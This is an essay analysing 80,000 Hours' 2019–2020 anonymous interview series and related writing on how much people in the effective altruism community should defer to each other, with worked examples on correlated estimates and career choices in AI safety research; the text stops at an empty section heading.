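# 80,000 Hours' anonymous advice on how much to defer to the effective altruism community

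## The interview series and how its answers were collected

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. It publishes a career guide, a podcast and a job board, and ranks preventing an AI-related catastrophe first on its list of problems to work on. It belongs to the effective altruism (EA) community, a network of people and organisations trying to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Its advice carries a lot of weight in that community. When 80,000 Hours asked people to name its biggest flaws, one said it had "kind of cornered the market" on career advice in the community, and worried that readers took that advice "as gospel".

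Between October 2019 and June 2020, 80,000 Hours published fifteen collections of anonymous answers from people whose work it respected. It never asked them how much a person should defer to the EA community, meaning how far to adopt its beliefs and plans on trust, but many of them discussed this while answering questions about bad habits, failed careers or the community's flaws. The closest anyone came to the question itself was a rhetorical question in 80,000 Hours' *What's good career advice you wouldn't want to have your name on?* (2019), where a speaker listed whether to defer more or less to advice alongside how much holiday to take and when to leave a job. The speaker thought general advice fails on all of these, because some people defer too little and others far too much.

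### Deference and related terms

Suppose some friends are planning a hike. Anna studies the map and concludes that the walk will take three hours. This is her *independent impression*, which is what she would believe from the arguments and evidence before counting anyone else's beliefs. Ben, who reads maps about as well as Anna, separately estimates five hours. If Anna then moves her estimate to four, she is *peer-updating*, which means moving her view towards those of people she considers about equally well placed to judge. Four hours is now her *all-things-considered belief*, the one she holds after also counting other people's views as evidence, and it is the sensible one to use when deciding how much food to pack. Carla says five hours because Ben did, without looking at the map. This is *deference*, which means adopting a belief or a plan because others hold or recommend it, without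 having checked the reasons oneself.

None of these people is being foolish, but their answers can mislead a fourth friend who asks all three how long the walk will take. The friend hears four, five and five hours, which average four hours and forty minutes, while the two readings of the map average four hours. Ben's reading influenced all three answers, and the fourth friend can't know this unless the others explain where their numbers came from. In a community of thousands, an apparent consensus could rest on a handful of people who looked at the evidence.

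The interviewees used this vocabulary loosely. "Peer-updating" appears without a definition in two 80,000 Hours pieces from 2020, *What are the biggest flaws of the effective altruism community?* and *How should the effective altruism community think about diversity?* A speaker in 80,000 Hours' *How have you seen talented people fail in their work?* (2019) talked instead about "inside views" and the "outside view", meaning roughly a person's own judgement and the judgement of others.

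### Fifteen entries and 23 questions

The series grew out of 80,000 Hours' *Career advice I wish I'd been given when I was young*, published in April 2019. This was a written list of advice that one anonymous reader had passed on, aimed especially at people interested in public policy. It recommended, among other things, polling trusted people before making career decisions and reading things that people nearby are not reading. The list was well received, so the organisation interviewed more people for a second round. According to 80,000 Hours' *Unconventional advice*, an index of its articles, the first entry came out on 3 October 2019. Six more followed by the end of that year and seven between January and April 2020, and the last appeared in June.

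80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, the page that collects the entries, gives two aims for the series. The first was to let people speak freely. The organisation wrote that successful people often have opinions they don't want to attach their names to, for instance because readers might mistake a personal view for their employer's official position. The second was to show the range of people's opinions, including some that its own staff disagreed with, "sometimes very strongly".

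There is some evidence that anonymity drew out views that people otherwise kept back. In the final entry, 80,000 Hours' *Are there myths you feel obliged to support publicly?*, one speaker doubted that people focused on the long-run future should give climate change more attention. They felt pressure to call it an important catastrophic risk, and disputed the claim in public much less vigorously than they thought right. Another speaker admitted to talking up their own field. Both admissions matter to anyone inclined to defer, because they suggest that what respected people say in public is an imperfect guide to what they think.

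When the series ended, the organisation's account on the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, announced a total of 23 questions in *What 80,000 Hours learned by interviewing people we respect 'anonymously'* (80000_Hours, 2020). The announcement does not break the total down, but it matches the number of questions in the entries. The fourth entry, *If you were 18 again, what would you do differently*, has four numbered questions about the speakers' own careers, the fifteenth has six, and the other thirteen have one each. The only doubtful case is *Should the effective altruism community grow faster or slower?* (80,000 Hours, 2020), which has three question marks under a single heading about the growth of the movement. The total of 23 counts that heading as one question.

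The wording of the questions affects what readers can learn from the answers. Nine of the 23 questions ask the speaker to name something wrong: a way talented people fail, a thing people overrate, a bad habit, a common mistake, the worst advice, or the flaws of an institution. No question asks what the community's shared beliefs get right. Speakers therefore had more openings to complain that people in the community trust each other too much than to say that newcomers should listen more, though a few did say the latter.

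### From interview to published page

80,000 Hours chose interviewees whose work it admired. Many of them, though not all, shared its views on the importance of the long-term future, and some worked on problems it considered especially important. They were not a representative sample of the EA community, let alone of people who had considered the community's ideas and rejected them. Their criticisms of the community's conventional wisdom are therefore unlikely to stem from an outsider's hostility. But people close to an organisation may also share its blind spots, and interviews with them alone would not reveal this.

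The interviewees spoke their answers aloud, usually without preparation. Staff transcribed the interviews, sometimes altered the tone or word choice, checked the result with the speaker, and published excerpts under short headings. The check protects against misquotation, but it does not make the exact phrasing reliable. In the first entry, for example, a speaker calls giving general career advice a nightmare and adds an expletive, which is missing when the same sentence appears as a highlight at the top of the page. The omission does not change the substance, but it would be unwise to infer much from whether a speaker said that people defer "too much" or "way too much".

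The organisation also said that the answers do not represent its own position, and that some contradict its advice outright. It warned readers never to put much weight on any single piece of advice, and added that its own views, like those of the interviewees, "will often turn out to be mistaken".

The summary of the series opens with two contradictory answers. One speaker had seen talented people fail by being too jumpy, and thought people should take a job expecting to stay several years and be very reluctant to leave one that is going well. Another wanted people to start asking, as soon as they begin a job, whether something else would fit them better, and to move on within a year or so if the answer was yes. An editor who wants to show a range of opinion would have good reason to print both answers even if nine in ten interviewees had agreed with the first. The proportion of published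 answers on one side of a dispute is therefore weak evidence of the proportion of interviewees on that side.

In the same summary, 80,000 Hours listed the themes it had heard repeatedly. The leading one was that people need to work out for themselves whether a piece of advice applies to them, which the organisation took as a lesson to be careful with its own advice. Five of the other twelve themes were about how people live: they neglect their mental health, do not think enough about their life as a whole, care too much about status, fuss over personal decisions such as whether to be vegan, and should look harder for work they enjoy. Four career themes were that people put too much weight on the organisation's "priority paths" (the careers it recommends most strongly), that poor hiring can be the biggest mistake of a career, that quantitative degrees are often better, and that talented people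 in the community should usually embrace risk. The remaining themes were that groupthink is one of the community's biggest problems, that the community should build a great culture before expanding, and that diversity is really important.

Groupthink, the priority paths and the leading theme all bear directly on deference. Only the leading theme comes with any indication of how often it was raised, in the form of links to six responses. For the other twelve themes, "recurring" could mean three speakers or fifteen.

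### Weighing people without names

80,000 Hours did not publish the number of people it interviewed, so readers cannot convert a count of the answers into a percentage of interviewees. They also cannot tell whether two similar answers came from the same person, because the answers lack consistent labels, such as "Guest 4", which would have kept the speakers anonymous.

Two answers, one about the community's flaws and one about diversity, use the unusual term "peer-updating". In both, the speaker wants more people to spend years forming their own worldview and thinks the community tends to punish those who try. The shared term suggests that one person gave both answers, but neither page settles this, and they may be two people who noticed the same thing. A reader who treats the answers as independent evidence of groupthink could be counting one person twice, as the hikers did with Ben. Even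 if the speakers are different people, they may be colleagues or friends who formed their opinions in conversation with each other.

The speakers' expertise is just as hard to judge. A few reveal something about their background, so readers know what sort of experience lies behind the advice. The speaker in the second entry, for example, urges junior researchers to specialise and admits to having flitted between fields for many years. By contrast, a speaker in 80,000 Hours' *What bad habits do you see* says that people in the community put far too much trust in its estimates of when very capable AI will arrive, but never mentions whether they work on AI. If the speaker had helped to produce such estimates, the remark would be close to inside testimony about how thin the evidence was. It would be much weaker evidence if it came from a fundraiser or an animal welfare campaigner, although it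 might still be right.

In a comment on the forum announcement on 28 June 2020, ten days after it was posted, Jamie Harris found it hard to know how much weight to give the advice without knowing the speaker's cause area, organisation, type of role and involvement with EA. Most of that information would also have helped readers identify the speaker, so 80,000 Hours could not have supplied all of it and kept its promise of anonymity. Broad descriptions such as "works on AI policy" or "runs a charity" might have been a workable compromise, though they would still have carried some risk of identifying people in such a small community.

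In December 2020 Ozzie Gooen added that the responses seemed to fall into clusters, though this was only an impression and Gooen was unsure exactly what the clusters were. One appeared to come from people who did not feel elite and were frustrated that the community did not accommodate them. Another came from people who feared that the community was becoming too friendly and no longer disagreed where it mattered. Each description fits some of the answers. Some speakers complain about elitism or a combative style that puts newcomers off, and one, imagining the community's disappearance, blames a gradual decline in the quality of the people it attracts. If Gooen was right, averaging the advice would be a mistake, because the speakers were worried about different failures and perhaps had different listeners in mind. According to the forum announcement, they usually spoke as if to people in the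 EA community. Advice to "rely more on your own judgement" may be good for a keen member who has read little else but poor for a stranger who already relies only on their own judgement.

Readers who want to use the series as advice on deference must first decide how far to trust anonymous advisers on a website that recommends careers. One speaker seems to have anticipated this problem. In 80,000 Hours' *What mistakes do people most often make*, after a long argument for becoming very good at something, this person tells readers not to pick a job "because a website told you to pick the job". Readers cannot defer to the speakers on the strength of their records, because they don't know who the speakers are, but they can still check the reasons the speakers gave.

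## The view that people in the community defer too much

Most of the complaints that people in the EA community trust each other too much appear in three entries, which 80,000 Hours published between December 2019 and March 2020. The objections differ, and a reader could accept one while rejecting the others. All the speakers were reporting impressions, and none offered a survey or even a rough count of how often people adopt a belief or a plan on trust.

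### A thinly checked consensus

In the bluntest answer in 80,000 Hours' *What bad habits do you see*, the speaker complained that people trust AI timelines too much, along with opinions on how hard it will be to make AI systems do what people intend (the alignment problem). The speaker said that a small number of people had "kind of made up" most of these opinions and that nobody had vetted them very heavily. The speaker wanted people in the community to be "very suspicious of each other".

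This speaker accepted that much of the community's conventional wisdom was a best guess, but objected to how much people were betting on it. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years. That is a good reason to learn about AI, but a poor reason to abandon a degree that would be valuable if the transformation doesn't happen. The speaker expected people in the community to change their minds a lot, and thought they might be better off building general skills and keeping many options open.

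At least one researcher made a similar complaint under his own name. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a community conference, Garfinkel (2018) examined the argument that an accident with advanced AI could derail civilisation. The published case still consisted mostly of one book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and essays by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Many AI researchers doubted the argument, but very few had written a detailed rebuttal.

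The talk only partly supports the anonymous speaker, since it was about accidents, not timelines. Garfinkel also said that many arguments existed only in people's heads or in private conversation, and that he couldn't judge how compelling they were. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the few published arguments how thorough the thinking was. Garfinkel was still fairly optimistic about AI safety as an area to work in, partly because he thought that probably fewer than a hundred people were working on AI's long-term risks.

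Keeping options open also means that, if the best guess turns out to be right, someone who spends five years building general skills starts on the problem five years late. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public record of its errors, shows that the organisation had been worried about this. In its review of 2017, it regretted leading readers towards consulting and similar jobs, when most of them would have done better to enter a priority path directly or go to graduate school. It made an exception for people who were very uncertain about what to aim for. The disagreement is therefore about how uncertain people ought to be. If the anonymous speaker was right about the evidence, the exception applied to far more people than the organisation thought.

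### What a community learns from people who think separately

One speaker in 80,000 Hours' *What are the biggest flaws of the effective altruism community?* raised a different objection, that too few people form their own worldview. This objection would hold even if the consensus were well checked. The speaker held up as a model Carl Shulman, a researcher who had spent years going through the most important arguments about influencing the long-run future, along with moral philosophy, the nature of morality and much else. They also named Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, and Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology.

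The speaker thought that plenty of people were smart enough for this work but that no career path led to it. Academics have to write papers that each cover one narrow part of the problem, and most research organisations are similar. The work also takes a certain personality, and the speaker thought the culture discouraged it. A few "super-geniuses" were allowed to build their own worldview, while anyone else who tried could expect to be "punished for not believing the median views of the community".

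Readers could easily take this praise as another reason to defer, by finding out what Shulman thinks and believing it. A separate answer in the same entry, which was reposted on the EA Forum as *Anonymous contributors on flaws of the EA community* (Gertler, 2020), warns against such deference. Its speaker said that too many people believe some group has thought everything through carefully, when that group's views contain "probably only a little bit" of wisdom. This doubt that anyone has worked out very much is in tension with the praise for Shulman, which implies that a few people understand far more than the rest.

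The speaker who praised Shulman was "extremely pro peer-updating in general", but said they learned more from ten people with different, honestly formed opinions than from ten who keep adjusting their opinions to each other's. These two views are consistent, as some arithmetic shows.

### Ten estimates that are worth about two

In an invented example, ten people each estimate the year in which AI will reach some level of capability. None of them tends to guess too early or too late, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 years, which is roughly how far off it will typically be. If the ten errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average has a standard error of 10/√10, or about 3.2 years.

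Now suppose that all ten learned about the subject from the same book. Any mistake in the book pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging cannot remove it. If the correlation ρ between any two people's errors is 0.5, half of the variance of each estimate (its squared standard error, here 100) comes from the book and half from the person's own reasoning. Averaging leaves the book's 50 unchanged and reduces the other 50 to 5. The variance of the average is therefore 55, and its standard error is the square root of that, about 7.4 years.

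Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For n equally reliable sources, Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give that smaller number as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that the number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand people's estimates are worth no more than two independent ones.

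Each of the ten still benefits from adopting the average, because doing so reduces their standard error from 10 years to 7.4. Updating toward peers is therefore worthwhile even though their estimates are correlated. But if all ten then repeat the average to others, those people, like the fourth hiker, hear ten identical answers that together are worth fewer than two independent estimates.

By the same arithmetic, an eleventh person who has read the same book barely changes the standard error of the average, which stays at about 7.4 years. An eleventh person who worked the question out from other sources, with the same 10-year standard error, brings it down to about 6.0 if the group weights the estimates sensibly. Even someone with three times that standard error would bring it down to about 7.2, a bigger improvement than another reader of the same book would make. This somewhat supports the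 speaker's wish for a culture that praises people for having their own worldview even when it doesn't seem very plausible. But it assumes that the unusual view is unbiased and that listeners know how little weight to give it.

The community gets this benefit, but an independent thinker who acts only on their own estimate bears its full error. They can avoid most of that error by telling others their independent impression and acting on their all-things-considered belief. If people said which of the two they were giving, their conversations would preserve much of the information that updating toward peers hides.

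Nobody knows ρ for AI timelines, because nobody can measure the errors until the event has happened. Where the right answers are known, correlated errors can have a large effect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models on about 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

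Human experts often agree closely too. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would run each year. The average correlation between forecasters was 0.60. They also cite figures above 0.8 for economic modelling. But these are correlations between forecasts, and forecasters who are all roughly right will also agree, so putting the figures straight into the formula would make the experts look less informative than they are.

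Discussion does not always make a group less accurate. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) notes that in experiments, seeing other people's estimates can make individuals more accurate but their errors more alike. According to *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025), the group gains overall if individuals improve enough to outweigh the loss of variety. A community whose newcomers know very little may therefore benefit from a lot of social influence, at least at first.

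People can also lower the correlation by reading different things. In an answer about bad habits, one speaker worried about people building their whole worldview from EA sources, which leaves the community "epistemically homogenous". The speaker conceded that this is hard to avoid when most of the people one talks to are in the community, but had found that reading widely, for example in history, changed how they judged some arguments. *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, an essay drawing on its author's experience of the community between 2015 and 2020, suggests why the problem might persist. Working with people who agree is efficient in the short run, so a group notices the benefits of similarity long before it discovers its shared blind spots.

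### Respect as a reason to believe

Better checking would not help much if people adopted beliefs for the sake of respect. One person who discussed the community's flaws had noticed that when a highly respected member changes their mind, many others quickly do the same. This person thought the habit was partly reasonable, since it makes sense to give weight to the views of someone clever who shares your values, but said it happened "a lot more than it probably should".

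In another answer about the community's flaws, the speaker said that belief in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a top priority, had become "something of a status thing". According to the speaker, many members thought less of people who had not engaged with the arguments, or who had engaged with them and were not convinced. The speaker warned that a community that respects people less for disagreeing "will predictably be wrong about most things".

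That is probably too strong. The people who first formed the community's views may have been right, in which case those who copied them to gain respect would be right too. But the speaker has a good point about agreement within the community. If people who doubt an idea keep quiet or leave, the idea will look popular whether or not the arguments for it are good, so newcomers can learn very little from its popularity. Garfinkel's talk describes a related pressure on people who are sceptical about AI risk but have no expertise. They may fear sounding ignorant if they object, and are unlikely to become experts just to make the objection. He suggested watching for "justification drift", in which the community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing.

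People who want respect can also defer without realising it. In the entry on bad habits, one speaker described people who want to work on a problem because others told them it is important, but who don't have a good sense of what the problem is and so struggle to identify what would help. The speaker had no objection to someone thinking "a bunch of smart people seem to say it's important", provided they recognise that this is their only reason. But the community respects people who understand a problem more than people who are confused by it, which gives people an incentive to convince themselves that they understand. In the entry on the community's flaws, another speaker said that if the community ended tomorrow, they would keep doing the same thing with their life, because they found the arguments for it good. Imagining this is useful for anyone unsure how much their plan depends on other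 people's approval.

Outside the series, Garfinkel wrote on the EA Forum in 2020 that there had been "too much epistemic deference within the community" over AI risk. A commenter broadly agreed, and remembered people in 2016 and 2017 poring over brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. At one time there was talk that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", but it was unclear which people or how short. The commenter thought most of those involved, themselves included, would have done better to take an online course in machine learning.

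The same exchange shows that such recollections can be unreliable. Garfinkel remembered people being unsure, a few years earlier, whether to encourage others to start PhDs in machine learning, since very advanced AI might arrive before they graduated. The commenter, who believed they had attended at least one of the same events, did not recall anyone seriously suggesting this, but another participant had heard it said. Since people this close to the subject remember the community's beliefs so differently, the anonymous speakers' impressions of how those beliefs spread also deserve caution. People who seem to rush to follow a respected member may instead have all read the same new argument and found it convincing. Telling these two explanations apart would require dated records of what people believed and why.

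### Career advice taken as gospel

One speaker in *What are the biggest flaws of 80,000 Hours?* (2020) thought the organisation's advice was generally pretty good but worried that readers take it "as gospel". Readers who hear only one adviser may not notice that the questions are hard and that smart people disagree about the answers. The speaker wanted readers to think the questions through for themselves, and added that they might still get them wrong.

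Another speaker in that entry said that 80,000 Hours seemed to assume people read every article and every later correction, when most see a headline and remember something much simpler. If so, readers who defer to 80,000 Hours may be deferring to a position it doesn't hold.

There is some evidence that this happened with AI. According to *Our mistakes*, a staff member informally polled several highly engaged members of the community in early 2020 about 80,000 Hours' views, then asked staff what they actually thought. The members thought the organisation valued careers in AI, relative to its other priorities for the long-term future, two to five times as highly as it did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the community's labour to go to AI as it did. The poll was small and didn't measure how many people had chosen a career because of these misunderstandings. But casual readers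 are unlikely to have understood the organisation better than these members did.

80,000 Hours found such mistakes hard to correct. It considered announcing that most people in the community should not work on AI, but feared that readers would overreact, as they had to an earlier post about earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate more). In the organisation's guide, *Advice on how to read our advice*, Todd (2019) had also told readers that its positions may change and that they should consider their own fit for a career, but such a warning does little for someone who remembers only the headline.

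Even a reader who understood the advice perfectly would have reason not to rely on it alone. One speaker thought the organisation had gone too far towards implying that there were about ten legitimate career paths, when there were "dozens and dozens" in which a person could make a difference. An organisation with thousands of readers has little reason to research a path that only three of them could follow well, so those three would never find it on a list, even though it might be the best path available to them.

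## The views that others' judgement should count and that the right amount depends on the person

Other interviewees thought people listen too little. They often wanted readers to listen to people outside the community, so their advice conflicts less with the complaints about groupthink than it first appears.

### Disagreement, feedback and experts

In 80,000 Hours' entry on bad habits, one speaker said everyone should notice that many very smart people who care about doing good disagree with them about how to do it, and that "confidence really needs to be justified" when this happens. The speaker thought it was natural, but a problem, to feel sure of being right when people with similar values and at least as much knowledge disagree.

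The speaker objected just as much to the attitude that "my friends and allies are right". By this argument, someone who got a belief about AI risk from friends in the community should become less confident in it after meeting a well-informed sceptic, so taking disagreement seriously can mean deferring less to the community.

The same entry includes a complaint that people start projects on their own without getting early feedback, and can waste a lot of time on the wrong thing as a result. If a project will eventually need other people's support, it is better to find out at the start whether they are likely to give it. Asking for feedback needn't involve much deference. For example, a student who learns from a senior researcher that two groups have already tried their plan can read those groups' papers and judge the plan for themselves.

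In the 80,000 Hours entry about what people would do differently at 18, one speaker says their biggest career mistake was getting advice from the wrong people. The speaker should not have trusted the people nearby, who were not experts. Finding the right people would have taken a lot of effort but made a big difference. In the eighth entry of the series, a speaker was amazed at how often people with experience will spare five minutes, which is usually worth more than anything online. Both answers give someone whose friends all belong to the EA community a reason to seek advice outside it.

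A few answers favour going along with others, mostly on actions. One speaker regretted hiring smart, hard-working people against others' advice. Another, in the fourteenth entry from 80,000 Hours, wanted the community to relax its norms of peer-updating to some extent, but thought they were very important for action, "because otherwise you end up with unilateralists". Unilateralists are people who go ahead alone with something others think is a bad idea.

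Suppose that ten research groups independently make the same discovery, and that publishing it would be dangerous. Each group has only a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, independently of the others. If each group acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they agree to publish only when most of them think it safe, the chance is close to zero. The groups can still disagree under this rule, as long as none of them acts alone.

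### Lewis's case for epistemic modesty

The interviewees gave these opinions in a few sentences each. In an EA Forum essay, *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis (2017) argued at length for the stronger view that, on almost every question, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of anyone else who is equally well placed to judge.

His main example involves two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at judging whether a tree is an oak. They tell each other everything they have noticed. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance that it's an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them, so the onlooker's best estimate is 60%. Lewis argued that Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%, because being Adam is not evidence that Adam is right. If the shape of the leaves convinced Adam, he already took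 it into account when he arrived at 80%, and using it again to outvote Beatrice would count it twice.

Averaging two people's estimates can go wrong when they have seen different evidence. In Lewis's example, someone flips two coins out of sight and both land heads. You learn the result of the first coin and a friend learns the result of the second, so each of you says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but once you hear each other's estimates the right answer is 100%, because either of you would have said 0% after seeing tails. It is therefore worth asking what a person's estimate is based on.

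Lewis thought that a person's own view should count for almost nothing when other people are much better placed to judge, just as a sundial adds nothing to an atomic clock. His rule of thumb was to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Someone who reads about macroeconomics for a few months and sides with one camp of economists barely changes the balance of opinion, so they have little reason to be confident in that camp.

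A common objection is that this view defeats itself. Few of the philosophers who study disagreement accept anything so strong, so a modest person should defer to them and stop being modest. Lewis replied that some of these philosophers may only be defending a person's right to keep their own view, without claiming that doing so makes them more accurate. He added that many theories have problems when applied to themselves, and suggested being modest about everything except modesty, which he admitted was inelegant. The exception does look arbitrary. But people can test whether averaging improves their estimates of, say, how long projects take by keeping a record, without settling the philosophical question.

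There is also the practical objection, which Lewis raised himself, that nobody discovers anything if everybody defers. A commenter under *In defence of epistemic modesty* described unpublished simulations of a similar problem. People guess a cow's weight one after another, each mixing their own observation with the crowd's average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight.

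Suppose individual observations are typically off by 100 kg. If 100 people each announce what they observed, their average will typically be off by 10 kg. If everyone after the first person instead moves halfway towards the current average before speaking, the average will be off by about 15 kg. The hundredth person's own guess improves from an error of 100 kg to about 50 kg, but the crowd has learned less.

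Lewis proposed that people report their independent impressions and keep their all-things-considered beliefs mostly for their own decisions. Everyone in the crowd could then announce their raw observation and bet on the average, which would be off by only 10 kg. Likewise, a researcher can spend years on an unpopular theory while admitting that it is probably wrong. Lewis conceded that this may be psychologically difficult, and that people who do groundbreaking work may need to be overconfident.

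Lewis's opinion of the EA community makes it harder to use his essay as an argument for trusting the community. He thought its members were too confident when they disagreed with outside experts, often without understanding the basics of the subject. He also thought they were too deferential to each other, and described "agreement approaching fawning obeisance to a small set of people". *Disciplined iconoclasm*, another forum essay, supports his criticism about outside experts, arguing that when people in effective altruism err, they tend to show too little respect for expert consensus. A person can defer too much to the community and too little to everyone else, so the series' complaints about groupthink are compatible with Lewis's case for modesty.

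### Whether this community deserves more trust

In 2026 a blogger who works for Forethought, a research organisation, argued in *Effective altruism has very good epistemics* that the community's leading thinkers deserve a lot of trust. The blogger had once wondered whether anyone had carefully vetted the community's central ideas, such as the claim that engineered pandemics threaten humanity's survival more than nuclear weapons do, but was reassured by getting to know the people involved. More than a decade of full-time work went into *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill. The blogger thinks people should treat a claim that MacAskill or the philosopher Toby Ord makes in a talk as an expert's considered conclusion.

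This is almost the opposite of the anonymous complaint that such groups have only a little wisdom to offer. Both claims come from people with some inside knowledge, and they may be about different beliefs. A decade of work on a book about longtermism is little evidence of how carefully anyone vetted an estimate of when very capable AI will arrive. The blogger also concedes that many beliefs became associated with the community "for largely sociological reasons", and someone who wants to defer would need to know which ones.

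The essay's other argument rests on the community's record. Its members warned about pandemics before COVID-19 and took AI seriously when most people did not. AI is the better example because public health experts had also warned about pandemics, so a person who deferred to those experts would have been just as well prepared. The community was right that AI would matter enormously, which is good evidence that its members can spot an important subject early, but weaker evidence for their more detailed claims.

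Other items on the list are less convincing. The blogger counts the community's acceptance of longtermism as a success, but a commenter replied that longtermism is a commitment about values, and that citing it as a vindication is backwards. The community also trusted Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. The blogger defends this by saying that he fooled most people and the markets too. That may excuse the mistake, but a community deserves special deference only if its judgement is better than everyone else's.

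Stories like this are easy to find both for and against deferring. Before FTX collapsed, one participant in a forum discussion argued for deferring less, citing FTX as one of the valuable ventures that experienced people had advised against.

The number of people in a community who hold a belief can't replace a good record as a reason to defer, since the community may attract people who already share its unusual beliefs. Commenters on *Ingroup deference*, another forum essay, discussed a passage that recommends moving towards outsiders' beliefs on questions where the community's views were unusual from the start. One commenter objected that the community might have a good record on exactly those questions, as it arguably does on AI.

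### Advice that depends on its reader

In the first entry, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, the speaker who said that some people defer too little and others far too much did not suggest a middle amount. They explained that even their own needs had changed. They had worked incredibly hard without a holiday at one point in their life and taken three weeks off at another, and they thought both decisions were right. They thought people should ask which sort of person they are, for example whether they are too eager to change jobs or too hesitant. To do the same for deference, a person could list the last few times they disagreed with an adviser and count how often the adviser turned out to be right.

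In another answer in that entry, the speaker said the biggest mistake in careers is listening too much to one person's advice, because so much of a career consists of finding something you can do incredibly well, and you can only discover that by trying things. An adviser may know a great deal about a field without knowing whether you will be good at it.

In a separate answer, the speaker called following advice "just because they said it" a warning sign, however great the adviser is. They thought that people who do their job really well usually know more about their situation than anyone they could ask. They meant advice from people who don't know you well and are reacting to your description of the problem, and they made an exception for asking a narrow question of the world's expert on it. Relying on your own judgement in this way works for someone deep into a job, but a beginner will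 have to take some things on trust.

Beginners who defer to others can at least say so. One speaker thought it acceptable to work on a problem because smart people call it important, as long as you admit that this is your reason. The same speaker said that confusion is the appropriate response to many problems. A student who admits that she chose her topic because her supervisor believes in it knows which argument she still has to check, and her friends know not to count her as a second person who has checked it.

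### Choosing what to take on trust

In *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities, tried to be more specific about how the right amount of deference depends on the person. It compared someone who has never looked under a car's bonnet with a hobbyist who has spent thousands of hours on engines. The first should trust a mechanic, while the second may know more than the mechanic about a rare part.

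The essay applies this to two donors. John has read one book about effective altruism and does not plan to learn much more. He gives 10% of his income to charities recommended by GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good, and the essay considers this ideal. Sally has spent years in the community, works for one of its organisations and knows of unusual opportunities that most others have missed. After several dozen hours of research, she splits her donation between the community's general funds because she thinks their managers know better. The essay calls this a real loss, since Sally could probably do more good by using her own judgement.

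The essay then matches questions to levels of experience.

| Experience | Example of what to defer on | Example of what to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Low: one book, and an hour a week or less for under a year | Which specific charities are best | Whether GiveWell is the best charity evaluator |
| Medium: three books, and one to two years in a local group | Which new causes are worth considering | Which cause to focus on |
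| High: two years leading a group and one year working for an EA organisation | What a specific organisation should plan to do | One's own trade-offs on ethics and evidence |
| Very high: years of full-time work and thought about the community's broader questions | How charities doing similar work compare | The biggest weaknesses of current EA views, and how to respond |

Investigating means reading the original arguments and their best critics. Asking a local group leader whether GiveWell is the best evaluator would only be deferring to someone else. Charity Entrepreneurship also recommends less deference on questions that depend on values. GiveWell may know far more than a donor about preventing malaria, but it is much less sure how to weigh saving a life against raising people's incomes.

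Suppose a computer science student has read three books, spent eighteen months in a university EA group, and wants to choose a first research project in AI safety. She is in the second row of the table, so she can rely on others for a list of promising causes but should look into whether to focus on AI safety. The table does not cover the choice between projects, but by the same logic she could get a shortlist from experienced researchers, then read the main papers and criticisms before choosing. However, the table is based on experience in the community, and this choice requires experience in machine learning. She may already know more about machine learning than the leader of her group and less than any doctoral student in her department.

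A contributor to the EA Forum proposed instead that the right amount of deference depends on the role a person wants to play. Explorers try to find what everyone else has missed, so they should avoid thinking too much like other people. Forecasters produce estimates that others will rely on, so they need to be accurate even if their conclusions are unoriginal. Decision-makers, who allocate things like money or work, should defer whenever others know more, but it may be unsafe for others to defer to them. Nobody plays only one role, and the contributor doubted that people can keep their own impressions separate from those they take from others for long.

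As an explorer, the student might sensibly choose a project that she thinks is less likely to work. Suppose the experts give approach A a 30% chance of working and approach B a 10% chance, and she believes them. Nine teams are already trying A and will almost certainly succeed if it can work, so joining them might add one percentage point to the chance of success. Nobody is trying B, so if she has a one-in-three chance of making it work, provided that it can work at all, she adds about three points. She can defer completely to the experts about which approach is more promising and still do something original.

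If she were forecasting which approach will work, so that a funder could choose between them, originality would have no value in itself. She should talk to people who favour each approach and report her own estimate separately from theirs.

The calculation for B probably overestimates a beginner's prospects. One in three is a high chance of success for a first project, and B may have no teams because several people tried it and gave up without publishing, which she might learn from a short conversation with an experienced researcher. The teams working on A could also teach her a lot, and a speaker in the first entry from 80,000 Hours told people early in their careers to look at how much they are learning and whether the people around them make them better. She might do best to join one of those teams now and return to B when she can judge for herself why nobody is working on it.

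## What later evidence says to people entering AI safety research

A few months after the anonymous series ended, Melchin (2020), a member of the community, described in *My mistakes on the path to impact* how following what she took to be the community's wishes had left her unemployed or underemployed for more than two years. The speakers in the series had left out this kind of detail.

### Whom newcomers follow

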